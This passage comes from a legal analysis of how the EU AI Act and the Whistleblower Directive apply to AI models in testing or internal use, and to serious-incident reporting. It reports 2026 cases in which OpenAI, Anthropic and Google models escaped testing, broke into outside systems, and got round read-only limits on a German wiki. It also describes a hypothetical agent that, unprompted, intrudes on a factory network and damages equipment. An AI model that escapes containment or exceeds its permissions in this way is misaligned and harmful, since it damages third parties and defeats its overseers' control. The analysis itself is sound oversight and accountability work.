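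The provision does not guarantee a lower fine, however. A company that honoured most of its commitments could reasonably ask for one, but if it promised a safeguard and knowingly dropped it, the Commission could use the promise as evidence that the company acted intentionally. In either case, the Commission must first find that the company infringed the Act.

A model provider cannot be fined simply for breaking the commitments it makes by signing the Code. The Omnibus did allow such fines for certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Under Articles 75b and 75c, if a company under investigation offers commitments, the Office can make them binding and then fine the company for breaking them.

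California's SB 53 is more direct, because it makes breaking a published framework itself finable. If the law applied to the engineer's employer, the state's Attorney General would only need to compare the company's promise to stop 99 requests in 100 with the test results, and would not have to prove that stopping 80 was too few. A developer that materially changes its framework must also publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

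These laws make it much easier to identify a violation, but they give companies a reason to promise less. It is hard to show that a developer has broken its framework if the framework contains only vague statements about "appropriate safeguards". Article 55 applies whatever the company has promised, so a provider in Europe cannot escape its duty to mitigate by writing a weak framework. But this makes reporting a breach harder for the insider, who has to show what the duty required.

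If a company uses the same framework in California and the EU, an employee in California who reports that the company broke it is reporting a violation of state law. Her colleague in Paris cannot rely on that violation, because the Directive covers only breaches of Union law. He should instead report the same facts as a failure to mitigate a systemic risk under Article 55(1)(b), and use the framework as evidence that the company itself considered the risk unacceptable.

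## Whether the duties cover models in testing or internal use

People inside an AI company often see a danger months before anyone outside can use the model. GPT-4, for example, was available within OpenAI for six months before its release (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). If Article 55 of the AI Act applies only from release, a company that ignores a risk before then has not yet infringed that article, and an employee who reports the failure may not be reporting a breach.

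Some models never go on sale. A developer may keep its most capable model for its own staff, who use it to write code or help train the next one. Other models cause harm before release, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's did when they escaped from testing in 2026.

### Provisions that point in different directions

Under Article 2, the Act covers companies that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and companies that place general-purpose models on the market. "Putting into service" includes a company's first use of its own system in the Union, but Article 2 uses the phrase only for systems. A company that only uses its own model in-house therefore does not clearly bring the model within the Act.

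Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) excludes models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) similarly excludes models still in research, development or prototyping. A company's lawyer could conclude from these provisions that the duties begin when the model is released.

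Article 55(1)(b) is hard to reconcile with that rule, because it requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. The lawyer could reply that a mistake in development, such as a flaw in the training data, may only become dangerous after release, and that companies go on developing models they already sell. The word "development" is therefore weak evidence on its own. But under Recital 114, providers should evaluate a model, particularly before they first place it on the market, and should take appropriate measures throughout its lifecycle, so at least some of the work has to happen before release.

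The European Commission told Soares, for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), that the obligations apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The pre-training run is the long first stage of training, which may finish many months before a release. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models and the Code of Practice also treat the duties as covering the whole lifecycle, but neither binds a court.

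Pistillo, of the research organisation Apollo Research, removes much of the conflict by separating whether the Act covers a model from what a provider must do before releasing a covered model. On this view, the Act covers a model because the company puts it on the market, and the company must then be able to show that it assessed and mitigated the risks during development too.

This reading fits the text better than either extreme. Recital 114 would make little sense if the duties did not cover anything before release, and Article 2(8) would have hardly any effect on the most capable models if the duties applied to every developer from the first day of training. The reading is still hard to apply before release, because nobody can be certain then that the company will ever put the model on the market.

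### A model being prepared for release

That uncertainty doesn't matter for the engineer whose employer plans to release its model in two weeks, because she can report a breach that is very likely to occur. Even if the duty to mitigate begins only on the day of release, the company will breach it that day if its filters still stop almost nothing. She can report the planned release as the breach without having to show that the duty applies earlier in the model's lifecycle.

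The person reporting should describe the release plan as well as the test results. If the report says only that the model broke into networks in March, a company's lawyer would cite Article 2(8), because that describes a test. The report would describe a likely infringement of Article 55(1)(b) if it also said that the company will start selling the same model on a given date, with the same filters and no further work planned.

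Her position would be weaker if the release were nine months away. Companies test models to find faults and fix them, so a model that fails a test in March may be much safer by December. She would need evidence that the company did not intend to fix the problem, such as a decision to close the safety project or a signed contract promising customers the model without the safeguard. A company with no release date could say that it would never have released the model in that state, which would be hard to disprove.

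A model might cause harm while it is still in development, if it escapes from its test environment or a thief copies it from a badly protected server. Improving its filters later would not help. An employee who reports this kind of danger has to rely on the Commission's lifecycle view, or something close to it, because the failure she describes is complete before the company releases the model.

Her case is better if the company intends to release the model. Article 55(1)(b) expressly covers risks that stem from development, and a model that gets out during testing is a very clear example. She could argue that the company is preparing to market a model whose development risks it never assessed, and that this omission will be an infringement by the day of release at the latest. If the company then abandons the model, its earlier failure to assess those risks would be unlawful only under the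 lifecycle view.

### A model used only inside the company

An employee cannot point to a future release if the company plans to keep the model for itself. Pistillo defines internal deployment as making a model or system available only within the company that developed it. Its uses range from small tasks for individual staff to running large parts of the company's research. He is most concerned about companies using models to design and train successors, which might make those successors harder for people to understand or control.

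California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The AI Act has no such explicit requirement, so any argument that it covers models used internally must rest on its definitions.

Pistillo finds four possible routes in Article 2. To tell them apart, suppose a San Francisco company has an office in Paris, and staff in both cities use an unreleased coding assistant.

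His first route relies on "putting into service", which Article 3(11) defines to include supplying a system for the company's "own use in the Union". Giving the assistant to the Paris staff seems to meet that definition. This is the most natural of the four readings.

The second relies on "placing on the market", which requires a commercial activity but not a sale. Pistillo points to the Commission's general guide to product rules, which describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and to a 2023 regulation under which the term includes use in a trader's own business. The Paris staff use the assistant for business, so the company may have placed it on the market without selling it. Pistillo has doubts about this reading because it stretches the ordinary meaning of the words and would leave almost no difference between placing something on the market and putting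 it into service.

Under his third route, the company's Paris office is a "deployer" because it uses an AI system under its own authority and is located in the Union. The fourth route applies if only the San Francisco staff use the assistant and send the results to Paris, because the Act also covers foreign providers and deployers whose systems produce output that people use in the Union.

All four routes apply to AI systems, whereas Article 55 binds providers of models. Only the second could also apply directly to a model, and Pistillo doubts that it does. He relies instead on Recital 97, which says that a model "should be considered to be placed on the market" when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A model needs surrounding software and access to tools and data to do useful work, and a company that adds these has usually built a system. Pistillo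 therefore argues that almost any serious internal use brings the model within the Act.

This argument may be correct, but it depends on a recital that also contains an exception, which Pistillo mentions only in a footnote. The duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company would argue that its coding assistant meets these conditions.

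An employee can argue that the exception for internal processes doesn't cover the assistant if it writes the code that trains the company's products, because it is then essential to them. This argument would be weaker for a model that only summarised meetings, but the case would be stronger for one that sorted job applications, because that affects applicants' rights. She can also cite the next sentence of Recital 97, which says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations" because of the harm they could do. That sentence directly follows the exception, and its most natural purpose is to keep the riskiest models out of it, though the company could reply that no obligation is "relevant" until a model reaches the market.

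The Commission's guidelines support her to some extent. Pistillo notes that they list a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market. Read with Recital 97, this example probably covers only processes that matter to customers or affect people's rights.

He also argues that if the Act covered internal systems but not internal general-purpose models, it would apply to a company's weaker tools and miss its most powerful ones. That would be odd, but less so than it first appears, because the Act's heavy duties for systems apply mainly to high-risk uses and so would not apply to most internal tools built on weaker models either. The legislators may also have thought of general-purpose models mostly as products that other companies build on, and given little thought to a developer that kept its best model for itself.

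Where the assistant is used also matters. If only the San Francisco staff use it, the company has not put it into service in the Union, and the link in Recital 97 becomes much weaker. Pistillo's fourth route might still bring the system within the Act, but it is doubtful that it would also bring in the model. The Directive could in principle protect a worker in Paris who learned about the assistant from a shared project, but the company might not have infringed anything.

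### Research exceptions

A company might also argue that its internal model is exempt under Article 2(6) as a research model. That exception covers only models both developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", so a model that also drafts contracts or writes product code does not qualify. According to Recital 25, other systems that companies use for research remain within the Act.

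The Act does not define scientific research, though Recital 25 distinguishes it from research aimed at a product. Pistillo turns to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product research can extend to trials in a full-scale factory. He suggests asking how large and well controlled the AI research is, and whether it aims at a product.

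A small model that researchers train to deceive people, so they can study how deception arises, would pass both tests. A model that looks for ways to make the company's chips run faster would fail the second, because the company will use the results to build better products.

Pistillo admits that the comparison has limits. Some pure science is done on an enormous scale, such as at CERN's particle collider. A recital to the General Data Protection Regulation also gives scientific research a broad meaning that includes technological development and privately funded work, which a company could cite to argue that all its AI research is scientific. But the AI Act separates scientific from product-oriented research and the data protection rules do not, so a narrower meaning suits the Act better. The distinction is hard to apply when one project produces both a published discovery and a better commercial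 model.

Article 2(8) excludes a stage of work rather than a type of model. On Pistillo's reading, that stage ends when the company first deploys the model, whether to customers or to its own staff. The Act could therefore start to apply to a model that was previously only being tested once the company's engineers receive it for their daily work. He does not settle how much of the earlier training the exclusion covers.

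An insider who wants to rely on this reading needs to know who used the model and for what. An email announcing the model to all staff would help her more than another alarming test result, because it would show that the company had moved from testing to use. She would also want to know whether the model came from the same pre-training run as one the company already sells. If it did, she could argue from the Commission's lifecycle view that the two are versions of one model, and that the duties already apply to both.

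Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases, and warns companies not to assume otherwise. She emphasizes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems create new versions of themselves, because this often happens inside a company. She starts from the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role".

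That fact undermines a common argument for leaving internal models unregulated, that they can't hurt anyone outside the company, but it does not prove that the Act covers them. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a short version of Pistillo's argument, still calls the matter "an open question". An employee concerned about a purely internal model has a serious argument that the Act applies, particularly if staff in the Union use the model for work that feeds into products. She would still take a much larger legal risk by reporting than a colleague whose model was about to go on sale.

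Suppose her company had planned to release the model, but cancelled the release after learning what Article 55 would require and gave the model to its whole staff instead. She could also argue that this was an abusive practice, though the company might well have had other reasons for the change.

### Models released before August 2025

Article 111 also gives providers until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, even if those models are on sale to millions of people. An employee who reports today that such a model has poor safeguards probably cannot rely on Article 55 alone. She could say that a breach is very likely when the deadline arrives, but the company would still have months to prevent it.

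Developers replace their models often, so the transition period matters less each year. What counts as an old model matters more. Suppose a company released a model in June 2025 and has since given it further training, new tools and a new name. The company keeps its extra time only if this is still the same model; otherwise the duties already apply.

The Commission's view that a model's lifecycle runs from its pre-training run to its retirement helps insiders when a model is unreleased, but may hurt them when a released model is updated. Under this view, later training looks like part of the same lifecycle, so the updated version would share the original's release date. A version that the company retrained from scratch would be a new model, even under the old name.

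A court might not accept this for a very large update. The transition gives companies time to make existing products comply, and a company that used a 2025 base model to build a far more dangerous product in 2026 would be relying on it well beyond that purpose. It would help an insider to find out when the pre-training run took place before she reports anything.

### The escapes of 2026

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 and said in its August technical report that warning signs had appeared in late May. Soares reports that other OpenAI models also escaped from testing in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

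Anthropic announced on 31 July that its models had broken into three organisations, according to Fortune (2026). On 18 September, Google announced that one of its Gemini models had reached the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, Soares reports.

The AI Office's first requests for information, in late August, were general questions about security, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In October, it sent requests about the escapes themselves. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to Constantin.

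Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, spoke about the requests twice that month, first on 9 October at a special meeting of the AI Office's scientific panel. The Commission had called the meeting to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models, recursive self-improvement, and how well people can monitor models. Constantin reports that Virkkunen told the panel the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One topic of the requests was whether those providers run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

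That question concerns development, since companies keep models in closed environments mostly during testing. The Commission evidently thinks it is entitled to ask. But a request for information does not establish that anyone had a duty, and a company might answer only because refusing would cause more trouble.

Virkkunen's second speech, in Dublin on 14 October, was more forceful. She said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and that the Commission would take "all necessary steps" to make companies follow the Act. She did not name OpenAI or Anthropic, or explain why the Act would apply to models in testing.

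The formal investigations that Bloomberg expected in December or January had not begun by early December. According to Stanciuc, the Commission had asked both companies for more detail on the breaches, particularly whether any affected organisations were based in the EU. The AI Office also reported on its enforcement work to the Act's advisory forum on 16 November (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

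Even a formal investigation might not produce a ruling on scope. The European Commission describes technical discussions with providers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice", and a company might persuade the Office to stop there by promising better containment. National judges would then still have no decision to follow.

### Whether an escape brings a model within the Act

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the Commission is going too far. "The AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity," he told Euronews, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He said that the legislators never imagined models would escape during testing, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting a model into service.

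A Commission official, speaking anonymously, took the opposite view. The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and "has an impact on the EU market". The official thought this had happened at Hugging Face, which operates worldwide. Euronews also reported that the incident had affected customers in the EU, and that the Commission compares such cases to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

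Scannell's argument about the wording is stronger. A company places a model on the market by supplying it, and a company does not supply a model that gets out by accident. The phrase "impact on the Union market" appears in the Act's definition of systemic risk, where it describes the kind of harm that matters, not which models the Act covers. The comparison with a virus does not solve this problem either, because laboratory safety rules apply before anything escapes.

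Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models in testing. He described the Act as product legislation, centred on when a product reaches the market. The Office's remedies fit that description, since it can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and these orders would have little effect on a model that had never been on the market. Gori also mentioned the EU's new product liability rules, under which a manufacturer can argue that it did not want a product to leave its control. He wondered whether that claim should be enough, or whether regulators should look at what the company did to prevent it from happening.

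The last sentence of Article 2(8) gives the Commission some help, because it leaves testing in real-world conditions outside the exclusion. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, in order to gather data. Because this definition describes a planned trial, it is hard to argue that a test counts as real-world testing when it accidentally reaches another company's computers. Still, the exception for real-world testing suggests that the legislators were willing to exempt other testing partly because they expected it to stay in the laboratory.

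A failure to assess risks during internal research, which Bloomberg's sources described, is a better basis for the Commission. If a company went on to release the model that had escaped, or had already released a version of it, Article 55(1)(b) would require the company to have assessed the risks from the model's development. The infringement would be the poor assessment, and the escape would be evidence of it. Scannell's statement is too broad for such a case, but it is much more persuasive for a model that the company never released in any form. The internal model with the broadest role at Hugging Face may be one. The Commission would probably have to rely on Recital 97 and an argument like Pistillo's to apply the duties to that model.

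Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, holds that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, which assumes that the Act applied.

Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators check whether companies are keeping their promises under the Code of Practice. This could be a practical way to get answers from OpenAI and Anthropic, since the Code's commitments apply during development. It would not settle the dispute about scope, because a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to a model the Act doesn't cover.

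The choice between these views matters most to an employee who sees a problem before the escape. Suppose she works on a test environment in Dublin. An unreleased model has twice reached computers it should not have been able to reach, and her managers have decided to carry on testing. If the possible harm is large enough, then on the Commission's lifecycle view the company is already failing to mitigate a systemic risk, and she can report it. On Scannell's view, she has no infringement of the AI Act to report.

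The official's position would leave her somewhere between the two. If the Act becomes enforceable only once a model has escaped and affected the EU market, she would have to show that such an escape was very likely, even though she would be reporting to prevent it. She could reply that the official spoke only about when the Commission will enforce the Act, and that a company may have a duty before then. The official's words allow that reading, and it fits the Commission's written statement to Soares. But relying on it could put her career at risk, so if the company also has a release date for the model, she should put that date at the top of her report.

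## When an unreported serious incident is a breach

Once a model has caused serious harm, an insider may find it easier to prove that the provider failed to report the incident than that its safeguards were inadequate. Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires the provider to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and whether it has done so is a yes-or-no question. To prove that the safeguards were inadequate, the insider has to show how much mitigation the law required.

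A provider uses an incident report to tell the Office what happened and what it is doing about it. An insider, whose report the Whistleblower Directive may protect, tells an authority that the provider sent no incident report, sent it late, or left out something important. An employee who writes only that a model broke into a company's servers has described an incident, which can happen to a careful provider that has not infringed the Act. To report a breach, she should also say that her employer knew about the incident and did not report it.

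The duty also includes keeping track of incidents, so a company that automatically deletes its logs after a week may breach it even if it never learns of an incident. A vague report may also be inadequate. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in September 2026 that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies have to be precise about the measures they plan, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

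### What counts as a serious incident

Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction involving an AI system is serious if it causes one of the following harms, whether directly or indirectly:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under Union law that protect fundamental rights;
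- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" widens the definition. If attackers use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies because the ambulance has to drive to another town, the incident has indirectly led to a death.

The definition of a serious incident refers to an AI system, whereas Article 55 binds providers of models. If a model on its own could never have a serious incident, as a company's lawyer could argue, Article 55(1)(c) would have nothing to apply to. Recital 115 also says that providers should report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". A model can do little harm until some software runs it, so a serious incident will nearly always involve a system.

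The wording is harder to apply when the model and the system come from different companies. Suppose a software firm builds a medical assistant on another company's model, gives it faulty instructions, and a patient dies after following its advice. The system has malfunctioned, but the model may have followed the firm's instructions exactly. The recital suggests that the model's provider has to report the incident only if the model was a cause.

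Official guidance helps only a little. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 made the abstract definition of a serious incident somewhat more concrete. But the draft concerns Article 73, under which providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities, and the European Commission (2025) states there that the draft does not cover Article 55(1)(c). A judge might still borrow from it, because both duties use the same definition. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that, under the draft, infringements of fundamental rights count only if the interference is significant and large-scale, as when a recruitment tool discriminates. If a judge applied that threshold, an insider could not rely on a single unlawful decision about one person.

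Article 3(49) does not mention cybersecurity breaches, although they are among the most likely harms from an advanced model. A break-in counts as a serious incident only if it leads to one of the listed harms. This is easy to show if the break-in permanently damages a power station, but harder if the intruder copies a customer database. The closest match for a copied database is an infringement of data protection law, but in the Bulgarian tax agency case the Court of Justice held that a break-in does not by itself prove that the victim's security was inadequate. Lost data or weeks of repair work might amount to serious harm to property, but the Act doesn't say whether data is property.

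The definition also leaves out near misses. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use this term for events that could have caused harm but did not. For example, if a model enters a water company's control system and leaves without changing anything, Article 55(1)(c) probably does not require the provider to report it, because no harm resulted. If the provider has done nothing in response, an employee who knows about the event would do better to rely on the duty to assess and mitigate risks.

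### What the Code of Practice adds

Commitment 9 of the Code's safety chapter gives signatories a deadline for their first report, which depends on the type of harm. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the deadlines:

| Harm | Listed in Article 3(49)? | Deadline under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 days |
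| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and copying of model weights | No | 5 days |
| Death of a person | Yes | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights obligations | Yes | 15 days |

The Code's deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days resemble those that Article 73 sets for high-risk systems. Its five-day deadline has no counterpart in Article 73 and fills the gap on cybersecurity, at least for companies that have signed the Code.

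For harms with a 15-day limit, the reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). If a company has known about a break-in for a month but traces it to its model only today, the period starts today. For disruptions to critical infrastructure, a reasonable suspicion that the model was the cause is enough to start the period.

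The first report must give the dates of the incident, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence, the company's response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. If the company doesn't yet know something, it records the gap and files anyway. It then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report adds an analysis of the root cause, including any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. Signatories must keep the documentation for at least five years.

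On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a template for these reports, which providers can use to show compliance with Article 55(1)(c), according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The template's fields follow Commitment 9, though act legal would have expected a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

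The Code requires less for near misses, which Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, found in three of its measures. Signatories must take near misses into account when they identify risks, and after a near miss they may have to reassess their framework or update their report to the AI Office on the model. The report on a serious incident should also include any pattern of near misses connected with it. But no deadline applies to a near miss on its own.

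Companies have a reason to stay silent about borderline events, since the authority that receives their reports can also fine them. Wei and Heim, who studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical American industries, found that few systems are designed both for learning from incidents and for holding companies accountable, because the threat of penalties discourages people from reporting. A recital in the Code offers some reassurance by stating that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", but it does not stop the Office from using the facts in the report. Insiders' reports are therefore likely to matter most for borderline events.

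### Whether a missed deadline breaks the Act

Missing one of the Code's deadlines does not in itself infringe the Act, and the Code cannot add to the harms listed in Article 3(49). If a signatory does not report a cyberattack that caused none of those harms, it has broken its commitment under the Code but probably has not breached Article 55(1)(c).

For the harms that the Act does list, the deadlines are good evidence of what "without undue delay" means. A company would argue that legislators must have wanted more flexibility for models, because they wrote fixed numbers of days into Article 73 but not Article 55. That flexibility would be sensible, since the harm usually happens on somebody else's computers and the provider may need time to find out whether its model was involved.

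But the Code allows for this, because the deadline runs only from when the company knows of its model's involvement, and the first report can be incomplete. It also wouldn't make much sense to let a model provider take months to report a death that the provider of a high-risk system must report within ten days. A signatory has probably infringed the Act if it misses a deadline by several weeks without recording a reason, but probably not if it misses it by a day because its staff were helping a hospital restore its systems.

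Meeting the deadline may not always be enough either. Suppose a company has every fact it needs on the first day but holds the report back until the fifteenth day to protect a product launch. That delay is "undue" in the ordinary sense of the word. The company would reply that the Commission has found the Code adequate, and few judges would be eager to penalise a signatory that met the Code's deadlines.

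A provider that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, has only the Act's text to follow. The deadlines in Article 73 are the closest thing to a legal benchmark for such a provider. An insider could also cite the Code to show what other developers have accepted as workable.

### Hugging Face, a German wiki and RubyGems

Three incidents at OpenAI in 2026 raised the question of how far the duty to report extends. OpenAI did report the break-in at Hugging Face to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch argue that the break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

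One reason to think so is that a later incident might involve only unreleased models. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that one of the models in the July break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol, has been released in Europe, and its provider has to report serious incidents. Küsters, however, thinks in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident likely falls outside the reporting rules because the Act exempts testing before release. That argument is strong for the internal research model but weak for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

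A company may report out of caution, so OpenAI's decision to report does not show that it was legally required to. According to MLex (2026), lawmakers and legal experts have asked whether the Act needs updating to cover models that are still in testing.

The second incident took place on DSEwiki, which Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026) describes as a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. In May 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) began using the site. They had permission only to read it. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports that they got round this restriction and left about 18,000 messages, apparently to collect tips for their task. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, after outside researchers had found it.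 According to Reuters, as cited by The Next Web, OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks.

News reports conflict on whether OpenAI told the AI Office about the wiki incident. On 7 September, Regnier said that the Commission had received an incident report from the company. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) and The Next Web both presented this as a report about the wiki. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Regnier's words are the closest thing to a primary source, but they do not clearly identify the incident. "Beyond the incident report, we remain in close contact with OpenAI," he said, and he would not say when the report had arrived. He may have meant the earlier report on Hugging Face.

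Hennis, who writes for a company that sells AI compliance training, assumes that OpenAI filed a report on the wiki incident but argues that it may not have had to, because nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and harm to a little-used wiki full of chatter falls far short of serious harm to property. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, adds that the Code has no deadline for this kind of event.

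Hennis is probably right about the law. If so, an OpenAI employee who had reported only the company's silence about the wiki would not have reported a breach. She would have had a better case if she had written that thousands of agents had ignored a restriction for weeks and that the company had not reassessed the risk of losing control of them.

RubyGems, the public library of software packages, is a harder case. For four days in May, nobody could open a new account there, and the site's operators had to remove over 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). Kovacs's *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (2026) reports that in September researchers attributed the attack to OpenAI's agents and said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used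 the site for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the attempt to exploit the flaw.

A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about RubyGems and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had sent no formal incident report. Euractiv presents the missing report as a failure to follow the rules, though it also notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require one. It suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly.

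If the researchers are right, the RubyGems incident looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which the Code gives a signatory such as OpenAI five days to report. The case that it was a serious incident under the Act is weaker. The site recovered within days, so the disruption was hardly irreversible, even if a software library counts as critical infrastructure. The remaining ground is serious harm to property, which would depend on the cost of the clean-up and whether the malicious files damaged anyone's systems. It is also unclear whether the agents ran on a model that the Act covers.

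It also matters when OpenAI learned that its agents were involved. If it found out only from the researchers in September, it had no report to send in May, but it may still have failed to keep track of incidents. Hennis notes that the Code suggests monitoring software repositories and public forums for signs of how people use a model, which could have helped OpenAI notice both incidents. An employee who knew that nobody at the company was monitoring these sources could report that failure without proving when the managers learned of the incidents.

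### Why concealment matters

Article 5(2) of the Whistleblower Directive defines reportable information as information about actual breaches, breaches very likely to occur, and "attempts to conceal such breaches". The attempt doesn't have to succeed, so an employee can report an order to delete logs even if a colleague has kept a copy.

The word "such" means that the company must be hiding a breach. A company that keeps quiet about an embarrassing event it had no duty to report is not concealing a breach. Article 55(1)(c) also doesn't require a company to tell the public, so the weeks between OpenAI's leadership learning about the wiki and the company's first public statement are not evidence of concealment in the Directive's sense. Concealment depends on what the company told the AI Office and whether it had a duty to tell it.

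The hidden breach could also be a failure to mitigate systemic risks under Article 55(1)(b). Suppose a model helps a criminal steal a company's designs, and the logs show that the provider's filters let through every request. The theft may not meet the definition of a serious incident. But if the provider's managers delete the logs to hide how badly the filters worked, they may be concealing a failure to mitigate. An employee could report the deletion on that basis, whether or not the provider owed the Office an incident report.

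Concealment is also evidence of how the company saw the event. A manager who decides in good faith that an incident isn't serious has no reason to remove it from the records. Missing records can also be innocent, since companies delete old logs to save money or protect customers' privacy, and lawyers often tell staff not to speculate about an incident by email. Such an instruction is harder to explain if it applies to only one incident and comes shortly after somebody asks about reporting it.

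### An intrusion, day by day

Suppose a provider that has signed the Code sells a model in Europe, and a customer's coding agent runs on it. Without anyone telling it to, the agent breaks into the network of a furniture maker in Ghent and changes the settings on its machines, ruining equipment worth €4 million. This is very probably serious harm to property, which would meet the Act's definition of a serious incident. It is also a cyberattack under the Code.

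On **day 1**, the customer sends logs to the provider, where an employee on the security team reads them. The logs show the model planning and carrying out the intrusion. The company now knows that its model was involved, so the Code's deadlines start to run. EU law normally excludes the day of the event when counting days, so the five-day deadline would fall at the end of day 6.

**Day 3.** The two-day deadline does not apply because the victim, a furniture factory, is not critical infrastructure. The deadline would expire today if the victim were a power company and the damage had seriously and irreversibly disrupted its operations.

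On day 4, the security team reproduces the behaviour and blocks it. The company now knows the dates, the victim, the chain of events and its own response, which is nearly everything the first report requires.

The deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches expires on day 6. From day 7, the company is departing from the Code by not reporting, but it has not necessarily infringed the Act.

On day 10, a compliance manager tells the employee in writing that the company has filed nothing. If she complains, the company might say that the 15-day deadline for harm to property applies. That answer is weak under the Code, because the event was also a cyberattack, and the shorter deadline for cyberattacks would mean little if a company could choose the longer one. It is stronger under the Act, which does not list cyberattacks and treats this event as serious only because of the property damage.

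Whether the delay is already undue depends on what the company has been doing. If nobody has worked on a report since day 4, the six days of inaction are hard to justify. If engineers are still checking whether the customer altered the agent in a way that caused the attack, the company has a fair argument for a little more time, although it could have filed a report marked as incomplete.

The manager's wording could matter more than the date. If he writes that the report is late, the company may still send it. But if he writes that the company has decided not to report because the customer is to blame, an infringement is very likely even if it hasn't happened yet. The Directive covers information about very likely infringements, so the employee doesn't have to wait for another deadline to pass.

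On day 12, the manager tells the team to remove the customer's logs from the incident folder and record the event as a support request. The employee now has information about an attempt to conceal a breach. The instruction also makes it harder for the company to claim it was still investigating.

By **day 16**, the 15-day deadline has passed, and the company can no longer claim to be within any of the Code's time limits. An insider who reports from this point has strong evidence that the company has infringed Article 55(1)(c). If the company files on day 20, she can still report the delay, because the Directive also covers breaches that have already occurred.

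Her case would be much weaker if the agent had looked around the factory's network and left without changing anything. The company might still have missed the Code's five-day deadline, if the intrusion counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, but it probably would not have owed the AI Office a report under the Act. She should then find out what the company did after day 1. If it left the model as it was, she could report a failure to mitigate the risk of another intrusion.

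## What an insider must reasonably believe before reporting

An insider can be wrong about her employer's breach and still be protected under the Whistleblower Directive. Her protection depends on what she had reason to believe when she reported, because courts may need years to decide whether filters that stop four requests in five satisfy Article 55.

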